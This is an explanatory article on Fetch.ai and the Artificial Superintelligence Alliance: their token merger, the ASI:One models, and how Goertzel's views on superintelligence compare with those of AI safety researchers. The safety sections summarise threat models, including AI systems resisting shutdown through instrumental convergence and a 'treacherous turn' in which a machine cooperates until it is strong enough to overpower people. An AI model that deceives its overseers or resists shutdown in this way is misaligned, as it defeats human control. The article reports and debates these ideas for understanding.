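# Fetch.ai and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance: how a crypto project uses the word "superintelligence"

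## What are Fetch.ai and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance?

Fetch.ai is a Cambridge-based company that makes software agents and runs a blockchain on which those agents can do business. In March 2024 it agreed with two other blockchain projects, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol, to merge their crypto tokens into one. They named the new group the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all domains. The founders said they wanted to create one that large technology companies would not control.

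The abbreviation ASI has referred to the concept, the organization and the token. Here, "superintelligence" means the concept, "the Alliance" means the organization, and "FET" means the token, which the founders planned to rename ASI.

### Blockchains, tokens and AGI

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in matching copies. The computers follow common rules for adding entries, which makes it hard for any one operator to alter the record alone. A token is a unit that such a ledger tracks. The ledger shows how many tokens each address holds, and holders can send them to one another or sell them on an exchange, an online market for crypto assets. People use tokens to pay for services and to speculate on the price. (Engineers who build language models use the same word for a fragment of text, which is unrelated.)

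Many tokens also give their holders votes. Mayer Brown's *Three-Body Problem* (2024), a law firm's analysis of the merger, describes a common arrangement in which a company develops a protocol (the shared rules and software of a network), and a non-profit foundation then receives a large share of the tokens and puts major proposals to the holders. Votes are usually proportional to tokens held, so an investor with a million tokens has a thousand times the voting power of a customer with a thousand.

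Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of thinking. A program that only plays chess is not AGI, however well it plays. The Alliance treats AGI as a stage on the way to superintelligence.

### What the three projects sell

Fetch.ai runs a platform where developers can deploy and market software agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user, such as finding and paying for a service. The company's main product in 2024, DeltaV, combined agents with language models so that a person could ask for something in ordinary words and reach a provider.

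SingularityNET runs a marketplace for AI services, where developers offer algorithms and models and charge for their use. Its founder set it up to create a decentralized AGI, a research aim the other two projects don't share in this form. Ocean Protocol ran a data exchange and applications that sold predictions based on that data.

Before the merger, Fetch.ai took payment in its FET token, SingularityNET in AGIX and Ocean Protocol in OCEAN. A single token that all three accepted would spare customers from holding three currencies, a modest commercial benefit that does not depend on anyone building a superintelligence.

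### The founders and their biographies

Humayun Sheikh, the founder of Fetch.ai, became chairman of the Alliance's governing council. Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, became the Alliance's chief executive. Trent McConaghy and Bruce Pon, co-founders of Ocean Protocol, took the other two council seats.

The founders' credentials were part of the pitch for the merger. Fetch.ai's 2024 merger announcement, *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, calls Sheikh a "DeepMind veteran and founding investor". DeepMind is the AI laboratory that Google later bought, and "veteran" suggests that he worked there. The Alliance's own pages, published under the name ASI Alliance, claim less. *Team* describes him as a founding investor who supported the commercialization of early technology, and *Leadership and Governance* calls him only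 an "early investor". Neither page mentions a job at DeepMind. Mayer Brown, which has no token to promote, identifies him only as the founder of Fetch.ai, so the claim that he invested in DeepMind comes only from his own organizations.

The announcement calls Goertzel the "Father of AGI", in quotation marks, without saying who gave him the title. The Alliance's biography says he launched the term in a 2005 book called *Artificial General Intelligence*. If so, he helped to name a research goal, which is much less than founding the field. Mayer Brown again gives only his role at SingularityNET. Fetch.ai wrote that McConaghy had built AI-based software that "every chip designer uses", but the announcement gives no evidence for this sweeping claim.

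### The terms of the merger

Fetch.ai's token, FET, served as the base. It would take the new name at a rate of one to one, and the Alliance would mint additional tokens for holders of AGIX and OCEAN. Each AGIX would convert into 0.433350 FET and each OCEAN into 0.433226 FET, with no deadline.

The announcement allotted 867 million new tokens to AGIX holders and 611 million to OCEAN holders. Each amount equals the supply of the old token multiplied by its conversion rate. The remaining 1.15 billion or so of the planned 2.63 billion tokens was FET that already existed.

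| Old token | Supply before the merger | FET per token | Resulting FET | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FET | about 1.15 billion | 1 | about 1.15 billion | 44% |
| AGIX | about 2.00 billion | 0.433350 | 867 million | 33% |
| OCEAN | about 1.41 billion | 0.433226 | 611 million | 23% |

Fetch.ai put the combined value at $7.5 billion when the deal was signed, which works out at about $2.85 a token. ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, a press release, gives $7.6 billion, based on prices on 26 March 2024. Neither figure guaranteed a token price, because the merged token would trade at whatever FET was worth on the day. CoinDesk's *Three Decentralized Platforms to Merge AI Tokens, Create AI Alliance* first reported a starting price of $2.82 and then withdrew it for that reason.

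The $7.5 billion is a "fully diluted" value, meaning the market price multiplied by every token that will ever exist, including those not yet in circulation. Quartz reported market values that week of $3.3 billion for FET, $1.7 billion for AGIX and $856 million for OCEAN, or just under $5.9 billion together. At $2.85 a token, FET's share of the $7.5 billion is also almost exactly $3.3 billion, so nearly all of the difference between the two totals comes from AGIX and OCEAN, presumably because many of those tokens were not yet in circulation. Both totals are based on what traders were paying for tokens, not on money the Alliance had raised and could spend on research.

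### Separate organizations with a common token

The tokens merged, but the three organizations remained independent legal entities, each with its own leadership, staff and treasury (the tokens a project holds for its own use). In its announcement, Fetch.ai said each foundation was "free to do as they like" and allowed for two teams working on the same subject in different ways.

Mayer Brown compares the alliance to a joint venture, in which companies set up a common entity for one purpose and otherwise carry on with their own business. The firm pointed out that holders who approved the deal could be sure of getting a merged token, but not that the three projects would ever build anything together. A full merger would have put the projects under one governing body. One advantage of the looser structure was that each project could keep its foundation and priorities if the venture failed.

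### How the votes went

In March Fetch.ai had written that all three companies would put proposals to their communities. Two of them did.

Fetch.ai's token holders voted on three proposals. The first, to rename the network and the token, passed with 99.8 percent in favour (FXStreet, 2024). Benjamin (2024), in *Fetch AI, AGIX, and OCEAN Merger Bags 99% FET Community Support*, described it as the network's largest governance vote by participation. Voting on the other two ran from 8 to 13 April. The proposal to merge AGIX won 99.55 percent on a turnout of 43.79 percent, above the 40 percent quorum, according to Valopers' public record of the ballot, *ASI-02* (2024). The proposal to merge OCEAN won 99.75 percent on a turnout of 43.74 percent (Valopers, *ASI-03*, 2024).

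Despite these large majorities, turnout cleared the quorum by less than four points. The AGIX ballot drew about 242 million FET, which at that turnout implies some 552 million eligible tokens, a little under half the supply. Probably only tokens that holders had locked up to help run the chain could vote. The 241 million FET in favour were about a fifth of the supply. Because the ballot counted tokens, these figures don't show how many people voted.

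SingularityNET needed approval from a supermajority of its token holders and got it, though CoinGape's *SingularityNET (AGIX) Holders Endorses ASI Alliance* reports only a significant majority and gives no tally. Ocean Protocol approved the deal without asking its token holders, according to Mayer Brown. Fetch.ai announced the result on 16 April in *$ASI Token Merger Approved!* (2024) and reported majority approval "from each community", but the post names only the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET communities as having voted.

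### CUDOS joins

In September 2024 the Alliance took in a fourth project, CUDOS, which rents out computing power for AI from distributed hardware. Voting ran from 19 to 24 September. The Alliance announced the approval three days later in a press release that detailed the terms but gave no vote count.

The base rate was 112.427 CUDOS for one FET. A 5 percent merger fee raised the price for holders to 118.344 CUDOS (112.427 divided by 0.95). Converting all 10 billion existing CUDOS at the base rate required about 88.9 million new FET. This raised the planned FET supply from 2.63 billion to about 2.72 billion, the figure in The Defiant's *AI-Focused ASI Alliance Aims To Onboard Cudos As Fourth Member*.

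### The ticker that did not change

The founders planned to change the token's ticker, the short code under which exchanges list it, from FET to ASI on 11 June 2024 and to merge the tokens two days later. On 11 June, the ASI Alliance postponed the merger to 15 July, saying that outside partners had not finished their work. It then split the merger into phases and began converting tokens on 1 July, leaving the ticker change for later. When the ASI Alliance declared the first phase complete, with more than half of the circulating supply merged, the token was still trading as FET.

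The old name stuck for a technical reason. Balances of a token like FET are stored in a smart contract, a program on the blockchain, and nobody wrote a new contract for ASI. According to The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET*, FET took on the new branding, but most exchanges and data services kept listing it as before. Conversion was also voluntary, and unconverted AGIX and OCEAN remained valid on their original contracts. The founders had announced ASI as a new universal token, but it was in substance an enlarged FET.

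By May 2025 the ASI Alliance's own website used the name FET for the common token. A CoinDesk price page in June 2026 combined the two names as "Artificial Superintelligence Alliance (FET)". On 4 December 2026, two and a half years after the date set for the change, the major exchange Bybit opened a new contract for betting on the token's price, still under the code FET, according to EconoTimes' *Bybit Lists FETUSDT Perpetual With Leverage Available Up to 75x* (2026).

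### Members and legal form

Since Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, the Alliance has had three members, which its documentation listed in June 2026 as Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and CUDOS. The *Team* listing of April 2026 still had Goertzel as chief executive and Sheikh as chairman. It also included Matt Hawkins, the founder of CUDOS, and Janet Adams, SingularityNET's chief operating officer and a director of the Alliance. Some of the Alliance's pages are out of date. *Leadership and Governance*, for example, still lists Pon and McConaghy as Ocean's representatives. The Alliance's index of documents also contains a proposal to admit another project, PAAL AI, which is not listed as a member.

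The legal body is a company called Superintelligence Alliance Ltd, whose members appoint directors to its board. According to ASI Alliance's *From the Board of Directors of Superintelligence Alliance LTD*, Ocean gave notice on 9 October 2025 that it was resigning as a member and removing the directors it had appointed. In 2024 the founders had planned a foundation incorporated in Singapore. The board's statement gives no place of registration, so we can't tell from it whether the company is that foundation under another name.

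Holding FET does not make anyone a member of this company. Under the rules proposed in 2024, admitting a new project, increasing the token supply or amending the council's constitution required the approval of two thirds of the council and a majority vote of token holders. Each of the three founding foundations then had to ratify the decision. Mayer Brown noted that nobody had explained how the foundations would identify their own voters once their separate tokens were gone. The firm also noted that neither the council nor the foundations owed token holders the kind of legal duties that directors of an ordinary company owe to the business and its shareholders.

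## What does the Alliance mean by superintelligence, and why does it want it decentralized?

The founding announcement, *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*, briefly defines superintelligence as the stage at which AI systems perform at "far-beyond human levels of competence" and can draw on effectively everything people know.

That wording doesn't specify which tasks count. Chess programs already play far better than any human, but they aren't generally considered superintelligent. The part about human knowledge is also easier to meet than it sounds, because language models already learn from a large share of what people have written online.

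The ASI Alliance's later pages add little detail. Its Research Lab page describes AGI as reasoning, learning and adapting "on par with human cognition", and says it will progress toward superintelligence, but doesn't define superintelligence. The Alliance's "about" page gives only a purpose for superintelligence, which is to help every individual tackle humanity's problems. Neither page, nor the announcement, gives a test for having reached superintelligence, such as a list of tasks or a threshold score, so readers can't use them to judge how far the Alliance has come.

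Goertzel, the Alliance's chief executive, doesn't think the definition matters much. In a 2026 debate with the podcast host Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he called intelligence a collection of practical capabilities and mentioned two formal accounts. Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg define it as a system's average success at reaching goals across all computable environments, with some environments weighted more than others. This would rank systems in principle, but nobody could test a system in every computable environment. David Weinbaum describes intelligence as a self-organizing system that preserves itself while growing into new forms, which gives no way to score it.

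### From AGI to superintelligence

In the announcement, the founders extrapolate to superintelligence from the rapid arrival of new language models in early 2024, writing that at that pace AI "could continue beyond AGI". A few paragraphs later, they ask only when and how superintelligence will arrive, "rather than if", though nothing in between supports this greater certainty.

Goertzel expects human-level AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and something significantly superhuman six to twelve months later. An AGI that can program as well as a good engineer could rewrite its own software, and he thinks this alone would make it 10 to 100 times more efficient on the same hardware. It could also adjust how factories make chips, which might bring another factor of about 100 within a year or two. He expects the first step to take months rather than a week because he thinks a sensible AGI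 would be cautious about altering itself.

Some people doubt there is much room above human ability. Goertzel replies that evolution does not build the best machine physics allows. Cheetahs are fast, but no one thinks they are the fastest runners possible. This is a good reason to think superintelligence is possible, but little help in predicting when it will arrive. Goertzel's factors multiply to between 1,000 and 10,000, but they measure efficiency. A system that computes 1,000 times more efficiently may not be far better at science or strategy, and his timetable depends on whether it is. His record on dates is mixed. Around 2007 he gave talks on reaching human-level AGI in ten years "if we really, really try", and he now says the world didn't try until ChatGPT appeared.

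The Alliance has also described a slower and more commercial route. It followed its vision paper, *Building Decentralized Artificial Superintelligence*, with supplements for prospective members. The supplement for PAAL AI, which makes chatbots for crypto communities, is titled *Artificial Superintelligence Alliance Vision Paper: Paal AI Edition*. It describes data from conversations with these chatbots as "fundamental to advancing AGI and ASI research". It also argues that more uses for the token would attract developers and so advance both AGI and superintelligence. Conversation data can improve a chatbot, but the supplement doesn't explain how a better chatbot leads to a mind that outperforms people at nearly everything.

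### The argument for decentralization

The announcement argues that the benefits of superintelligence are so great that they "should not be controlled by the few and must therefore be decentralized". The first half of the quotation is a value judgment that many people share. The second half depends on the assumption that decentralization is the only way, or at least the best way, to keep a few people from taking control, and the announcement does not argue for that assumption.

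Bernie Sanders, the US senator from Vermont, starts from much the same worry about billionaires but proposes public ownership instead. His *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* calls for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, and the government would have votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. The returns would finance direct payments to Americans and later health care, education and housing. This plan would spread the benefits widely while the AI stayed in the companies' data centers. Sharing a technology's benefits is different from sharing control over it, a distinction the announcement doesn't make.

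In September 2026 Sanders went further and announced legislation to permanently ban superintelligence, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In its argument for decentralization, the Alliance assumes that someone will build superintelligence, but an effective ban would prevent that.

The announcement's examples of harm are much smaller than its conclusion. It warns of closed platforms that lock customers in, are biased or ban users, so that people lose their intellectual property and their followers. It promises "exit ramps away from centralized monopolies". A social network user could make the same complaints, and none of them depends on AI becoming smarter than people.

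Advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the founders wrote that they aimed to use the scale of the merged token to secure chips and energy. They gave no budget. Goertzel told Shapira that SingularityNET kept a stock of tokens from its original sale and can use them to pay developers whose code runs on its platform. In future, he said, subscribers might pay in dollars while the software agents behind the service paid one another in tokens.

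How much research such a stock can buy depends on the token's price. At the time of the debate, the Alliance's token had a market value of $541 million, less than a tenth of the nearly $5.9 billion that the three original tokens in circulation were worth in March 2024. Goertzel said he did not aim to raise more money than OpenAI or Anthropic. He hopes to win as the free operating system Linux did, with volunteer developers, and to use the processors in people's phones and laptops.

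### Computing, data, ownership and governance

The word "decentralized" can apply to computing, data, ownership or governance, and a project can decentralize any of these without the others. A company that rents servers from a hundred owners has spread out its computing, but it still decides alone what to run on them. Similarly, a listed company's ownership can be spread across a million shareholders while one chief executive runs it.

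The Alliance's texts use "decentralized" in all four senses. The announcement says the founders will obtain chips and energy "in a decentralized manner", and that people should own and control their data. Fetch.ai later said the public could "invest, train and own" AI models. According to the "about" page, "all decisions flow through FET voting".

Ownership by investment excludes anyone who can't afford to buy tokens. The page that makes the claim about governance also states that each member "retains its own governance process", so some decisions evidently aren't made by FET votes. A few large holders could also outvote everyone else, even on a network of thousands of computers.

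Goertzel wants decentralized control over the AI itself, including how it may change its own code. The abstract of a 2026 talk, published by the Lifeboat Foundation, proposes that a blockchain should govern key upgrades to an AGI and that communities should be able to audit and constrain its behavior. The 2024 FET ballots were much more limited, deciding on a new name and on mergers.

### Goertzel's case against concentrated power

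Goertzel makes a stronger case for decentralization than the announcement does, based more on the danger of war than on the size of the benefits. He divides the future into the periods before AGI, between AGI and superintelligence, and after superintelligence. He worries most about the middle period, when AI systems would be about as capable as people or slightly more so, and people could still use them for their own ends.

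Goertzel told Shapira that the world has two realistic options during that period. Many groups in every country could each have an AGI, or Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin could each control a large one. In the second case, each leader would have reason to let his system modify itself faster than his rivals' systems, and a developer who stopped to test each change would fall behind. Goertzel thinks a benevolent world government that set a safe pace would be pleasant, but he sees no prospect of one in the next few years.

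After superintelligence arrives, he expects the many systems to merge partly into what he calls a mindplex, which is more unified than a society but less unified than a single mind. He argues that cooperation should prevail because agents who share ideas can solve more problems than agents who hide things from one another.

Shapira objected that he could not picture how a balance would hold once many independent groups had access to superhuman AI. Goertzel conceded that "there can be bad decentralized things" and that a mindplex could be malevolent too. He also acknowledged that an AGI running worldwide with no owner might look either essential to a good outcome or "really scary", depending on how much one trusts those same leaders.

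Another weakness in his argument is that the open code he wants would also be available to governments. A state with large data centers could run the same AGI on far more hardware than a network of volunteers has. Decentralization would then add new players without removing the ones he fears. Part of his answer is that he believes his own group can reach AGI before the large companies and the Chinese government. If he is wrong, his approach seems unlikely to prevent the race between states.

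The same reasoning partly counts against Sanders's plan. Public shares in AI companies would give the federal government votes and board seats, and Goertzel names the American president as one of the people he least wants in control of an early AGI. Sanders could reply that voters can remove a government but have no vote over a private company's board, or over a blockchain unless they buy tokens.

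### Sheikh's agents and ASI-1 Mini

Sheikh, the Alliance's chairman, talks mostly about commerce. In February 2025, Fetch.ai launched ASI-1 Mini, a language model meant to book hotels and restaurants through software agents. Sheikh said it would keep the value that AI creates "in the hands of those who fuel its growth". He sees the danger as large companies keeping the profits.

The name ASI-1 Mini suggests a small superintelligence. *Fetch.ai Inc. Introduces ASI-1 Mini* (2025) calls it the first "Web3-native" language model. Web3 is a marketing term for internet services built on blockchains. The model could run on two GPUs, specialized chips used for AI, and Fetch.ai claimed this made it eight times as hardware-efficient as another model, which it didn't name. FET holders could use ASI-1 Mini immediately, with a free tier and paid extras.

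Many language models use a "mixture of experts", in which a switching mechanism sends each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network, so the whole network does not have to run each time. Fetch.ai said it had extended this idea to whole models and agents. ASI-1 Mini would sit at the center, pass specialist questions to other models and leave actions such as a database query or a booking to agents. This is a plausible way to build a useful assistant, but the announcement does not give the model's size or training data, or say whether Fetch.ai trained it from scratch or adapted someone else's model. Without those details, outsiders can't judge how much of the work was new.

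The project's own pages credit different developers. The ASI Alliance's product page says the Alliance developed ASI-1 Mini, while *ASI:One Developer Platform*, part of Fetch.ai's documentation, says Fetch.ai built the wider ASI:One platform. That documentation presents the platform as a way to find agents for "everyday tasks".

By July 2025 Fetch.ai offered five main models under the ASI:One name. *Choosing the Right ASI:One Model* (2025) reports that they scored 85 to 89 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of academic and professional subjects. These are Fetch.ai's own figures. Even a perfect score would show broad knowledge at the level of human experts, not superintelligence, because people wrote the questions and the answer key.

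The current range has three models. The default, described in *ASI:One*, handles general requests, such as the documentation's example of planning a trip to Tokyo. According to *ASI:One Mini*, the model now called Mini is the fastest and cheapest, and suits jobs such as sorting customer support tickets. The most capable is *ASI:One Ultra*, which can make up to 500 tool calls, such as web searches or test runs, in a single turn. Fetch.ai recommends it for long research tasks and for checking code and contracts.

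Fetch.ai's pages for these three models list no benchmark scores, and no common test ranks them against the strongest public models of late 2026. One of the few comparable specifications is the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, measured in word fragments.

| Model | Context window | MMLU score from Fetch.ai |
|---|---|---|
| ASI:One Fast (July 2025) | 24,000 | 87% |
| ASI:One Mini (July 2025) | 32,000 | 85% |
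| ASI:One Extended (July 2025) | 64,000 | 89% |
| ASI:One, Mini and Ultra (current) | 200,000 | none given |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models | 1,050,000 | not applicable |

The figure for GPT-5.6 comes from OpenAI's *Compare models*, and OpenAI released a newer model, Astra, in September 2026. When Fetch.ai launched ASI-1 Mini, it promised that the model would "soon" handle 1 million fragments and later 10 million. The current models handle a fifth of the lower figure. Fetch.ai is well behind its own plans, and behind a large competitor, on a specification it chose to advertise. The comparison doesn't show which system reasons better, because a large context window doesn't make a model intelligent.

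Fetch.ai's documentation doesn't describe these models as superintelligent. They are assistants that call on other software, and "ASI" is their brand name. When Shapira asked about the token's history, Goertzel said that "hype goes faster than technology" and that "building a token called ASI is easier than building the actual ASI".

### OpenCog Hyperon

Goertzel is trying to build AGI through a separate project, OpenCog Hyperon, which Fetch.ai's documentation for its models does not mention. Hyperon is a software framework that combines neural networks, which learn patterns from data, with systems that reason by logical rules and systems that improve programs by a process like evolution. All three share a store of linked facts called the Atomspace, and developers write for it in MeTTa, a language in which a program can inspect and rewrite itself. SingularityNET has released the framework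 as open source, and SecurityBrief Asia reported that Goertzel wants outside researchers to use it to build toward AGI and superintelligence.

He bases the design on what he thinks language models lack. He told Shapira that they are poor at checking their statements against reality and remembering what they have done, and that they mostly recombine what they learned. Developers also stop updating a model once they have trained it, whereas a brain keeps learning as it works. He would keep the language model as a source of knowledge and put a different system in charge. His group is also developing an alternative to backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, so that a model could keep learning while in use.

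On its "about" page, the Alliance claims that its AGI researchers are the strongest group "outside of Big Tech" and that Hyperon, its AGI architecture, is the most mature one that does not rely on deep neural networks. The first claim depends on whether "Big Tech" includes companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and the page has no comparison to support it. On the second, Hyperon has few competitors, because few groups now pursue AGI without such networks.

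Goertzel described the results more modestly. His team had spent three years making Hyperon run at scale, and it now "basically works", but they were still moving decades of earlier prototypes onto it. The most promising product was OmegaClaw, an agent that uses the Atomspace to store its conversations, its actions and the reasons for them. Before changing its own code, it tests the change on a copy of itself. Goertzel called it the first system in his career that did far more than he thought he had put into it. He also said that its advantages don't necessarily show up on benchmarks, that it relies on ordinary language models for much of its ability, and that reaching human-level AGI would probably require a better kind of language model.

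He is now also looking for funding from sources other than the token. He said the work needs "a lot more compute" and more people, so he is starting OpenBGI (BGI stands for "beneficial general intelligence"), a new organization with both a company and a non-profit. He expects it to raise funds, sell Hyperon-based services to businesses and become the largest user of SingularityNET's network.

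## How do AI safety researchers use the word, and how does the Alliance's side answer them?

AI safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one, use the word "superintelligence" mainly as a warning. Goertzel was arguing with them about superintelligence long before he began selling a token.

### Good's and Bostrom's definitions

The British statistician I. J. Good described the idea in a 1965 paper, defining an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Goertzel's forecast that superintelligence will follow AGI within about a year relies on much the same reasoning.

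In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book on AI risk, Barrat points out that people who quote Good usually leave out a condition. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He began his paper by claiming that human survival depended on building such a machine early. In a 1998 biographical note, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

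The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made "superintelligence" the usual term. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defined it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", with social skills and wisdom counting as well as creativity in science. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

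Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), sets a stricter standard in *Superintelligent*. To qualify, a system must beat all humans by a significant margin, or perform as well as possible, in every cognitive domain. The second option covers games such as tic-tac-toe, where even a superintelligence can't beat a person who plays perfectly.

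The Alliance sets a vaguer threshold than Bostrom's, "far-beyond human" competence, but its plan for a decentralized superintelligence fits his definition. He wrote in 1998 that a group of networked computers could qualify. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Collective superintelligence* also applies the word to large numbers of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current system across many very general domains.

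Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition of superintelligence. They can do things that no individual can, but they are worse than a single brain at many other things, such as holding a conversation in real time. A marketplace where software agents sell one another services may be more like a company than an intellect, even if it runs on many computers.

### Why the word signals danger

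In *Superintelligence*, a short essay that predates his book of the same name, Bostrom (2009) observed that humans dominate the Earth because of their brains rather than strong muscles or sharp teeth. A machine far more intelligent than people might gain a similar advantage over them. How it used that advantage would depend on its goals.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued for what he called the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, making a machine more intelligent would not by itself make it kind.

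Bostrom also argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, which he called instrumental convergence. A machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible and one whose goal is to prove theorems would both do better with more computers and electricity. Neither could finish its work if someone switched it off, so both would have a reason to resist, even if they didn't value their own existence.

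The control problem is how to make such a system do what its designers intend. Giving it a reasonable-sounding goal may not be enough. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyzes their facial muscles into permanent grins. Testing may not reveal the problem either, because a machine too weak to win a conflict has reason to cooperate until it is strong enough. Bostrom calls the switch from cooperation to conflict a "treacherous turn".

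None of these difficulties depends on who owns the machine. Bostrom treats ownership as part of a separate "political problem" of ensuring that the people who control advanced AI use it for the common good. The Alliance's founding argument, that a few people should not control superintelligence, is about that problem.

### Current proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. The Alliance uses the same word for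 what it wants to build.

| | Safety researchers who favor restraint | The Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Far better than people in virtually every field | Far better than people, with no list of fields |
| Main danger | People lose control of the system, whoever built it | A few companies or governments control the system |
| Remedy | Delay or prohibit it until control is possible | Spread its computing, ownership and governance widely |

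The two sides agree more than the table suggests. Bostrom also worries about a small group taking control of the future, and Goertzel told Shapira that a superintelligence could kill everyone. Goertzel added that much weaker AI could too, if someone connected buggy code to the most powerful weapons.

Large AI companies use the word as loosely as crypto projects do. In 2025 Meta created Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised people a "personal superintelligence" to help them pursue their own goals. That sounds more like a capable assistant than the machine Good described. Microsoft wrote the same year about a path to "medical superintelligence". Bostrom's definition excludes a system that excels only at medicine, just as it excludes a chess program. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his 2024 start-up Safe Superintelligence after the product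 it planned to build.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2000 Yudkowsky visited Goertzel's company Webmind in New York, hoping to persuade its staff to stop building AGI or at least to think harder about safety. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Goertzel recalls that Yudkowsky also showed him a programming language that Yudkowsky was designing so he could build AGI himself. Goertzel later served as head of research at the Singularity Institute. He left on friendly terms, still disagreeing with Yudkowsky about the fundamentals.

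In 2010 he published his objections in an essay, *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He complained that the institute's staff kept moving from the claim that AGI might kill everyone to the claim that it almost certainly would. He thought delaying AGI also harmed people, and wrote that those who avoided creating beneficial AGI because of speculative concerns were "killing my grandma".

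Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence*, a long review of Bostrom's book, restates the "Scary Idea" as an argument in three steps:

1. Many possible minds would be much more powerful than people and indifferent to them.
2. The powerful AGIs that people create, and their descendants, will probably be indifferent to people.
3. Powerful, indifferent AGIs would probably harm people.

Goertzel accepts that such minds are possible. He thinks nobody can know whether they would do harm, since they might go somewhere people can't detect and leave humanity alone. He mainly objects to the claim that people will probably create them. He argues that developers will design and teach a mind rather than choose one at random. He told Shapira that a random child might not love him, but "my kids are not random kids".

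Shapira replied that much of a child's compassion may be inborn. Goertzel agreed that an AGI would need a built-in capacity for compassion, as well as the right starting goals and experience of doing useful things with people. He thinks this would be about as hard as other major engineering achievements, such as building a laptop or a bridge. But engineers learned to build bridges partly from failures, and they might not get a second attempt at a superintelligence.

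In his 2015 review Goertzel also argued that self-preservation might not be a universal goal. An AGI that builds only successors that continue its own identity should lose to a rival that builds whatever is most powerful, because the rival has more designs to choose from. This is a good reason to doubt that the winners would care about preserving themselves, but humans would still have reason to worry, because machines that kept building more powerful successors would still need chips and energy. Goertzel expects advanced technology to make resources so abundant that motives change, though he also says nobody can predict what such minds will want.

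### Has Goertzel described Bostrom fairly?

Goertzel's review quotes both of Bostrom's theses, and its wording of the orthogonality thesis closely matches Bostrom's 2012 abstract. Goertzel objects that this thesis relies mostly on the words "in principle". He writes that the laws of physics also allow a human head to reassemble itself into a three-headed robot chicken, but nobody plans for that.

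This is a fair point about probability, but the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and values are possible. It rebuts the hope that intelligence guarantees good values, and a low probability of bad values is still not a guarantee.

Goertzel admits that Bostrom never says outright that an AGI built by ordinary methods would probably kill everyone, but he complains about Bostrom's emphasis. One of Bostrom's chapters is titled "Is the default outcome doom?", and no chapter asks whether the default outcome is utopia.

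Goertzel is less accurate about Bostrom's proposals. He writes that Bostrom is "advocating" that the world's governments protect a small elite team of AGI researchers, possibly a single person. In the passages Goertzel quotes, Bostrom describes the security that an international project would need, and notes that all of humanity could in principle sponsor a project with only one scientist. Bostrom makes the second remark to explain that a project can have many sponsors without a large staff, not to recommend giving the job to one person.

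In 2025 Goertzel called the book "anti-AGI", but Bostrom has written that superintelligence could bring extreme prosperity and much longer lives, two of the benefits Goertzel hopes for.

### The 2025 reply and the debate with Shapira

In his reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Goertzel accuses them of treating beneficial AGI as impossible. A reader commented under his post that the book's claim covers only systems built with something like current techniques. Goertzel also criticizes those techniques and thinks his own Hyperon design is more likely to produce a benevolent AGI, so he is closer to Yudkowsky on this point than his post suggests.

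Goertzel also argues that intelligence and values tend to develop together. Mammals are generally more intelligent and compassionate than reptiles, and humans extend their compassion more widely than most other mammals. But mammals' compassion may come largely from having evolved to care for their young, and a machine would not share that history. He adds that developers can influence the values of language models through training, though training could also give a capable model bad values.

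In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel called the orthogonality thesis "very dishonest and misleading", but agreed that an extremely intelligent system with terrible values is probably possible. The two men differ mainly over how likely people are to build one.

Goertzel admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a nasty AGI would become compassionate as it grew more intelligent. He does have a mathematical argument that a suitably designed AGI that starts out compassionate would probably stay that way as it modified itself. This is more optimistic than his 2015 review, where he tended to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AGI free to modify itself would eventually abandon its original goals.

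The argument works best for systems with enormous resources, which could simulate the effects of a change to their own code before making it. Goertzel has no comparable proof for an AGI near human level. This leaves a gap in the period he considers most dangerous, between AGI and superintelligence.

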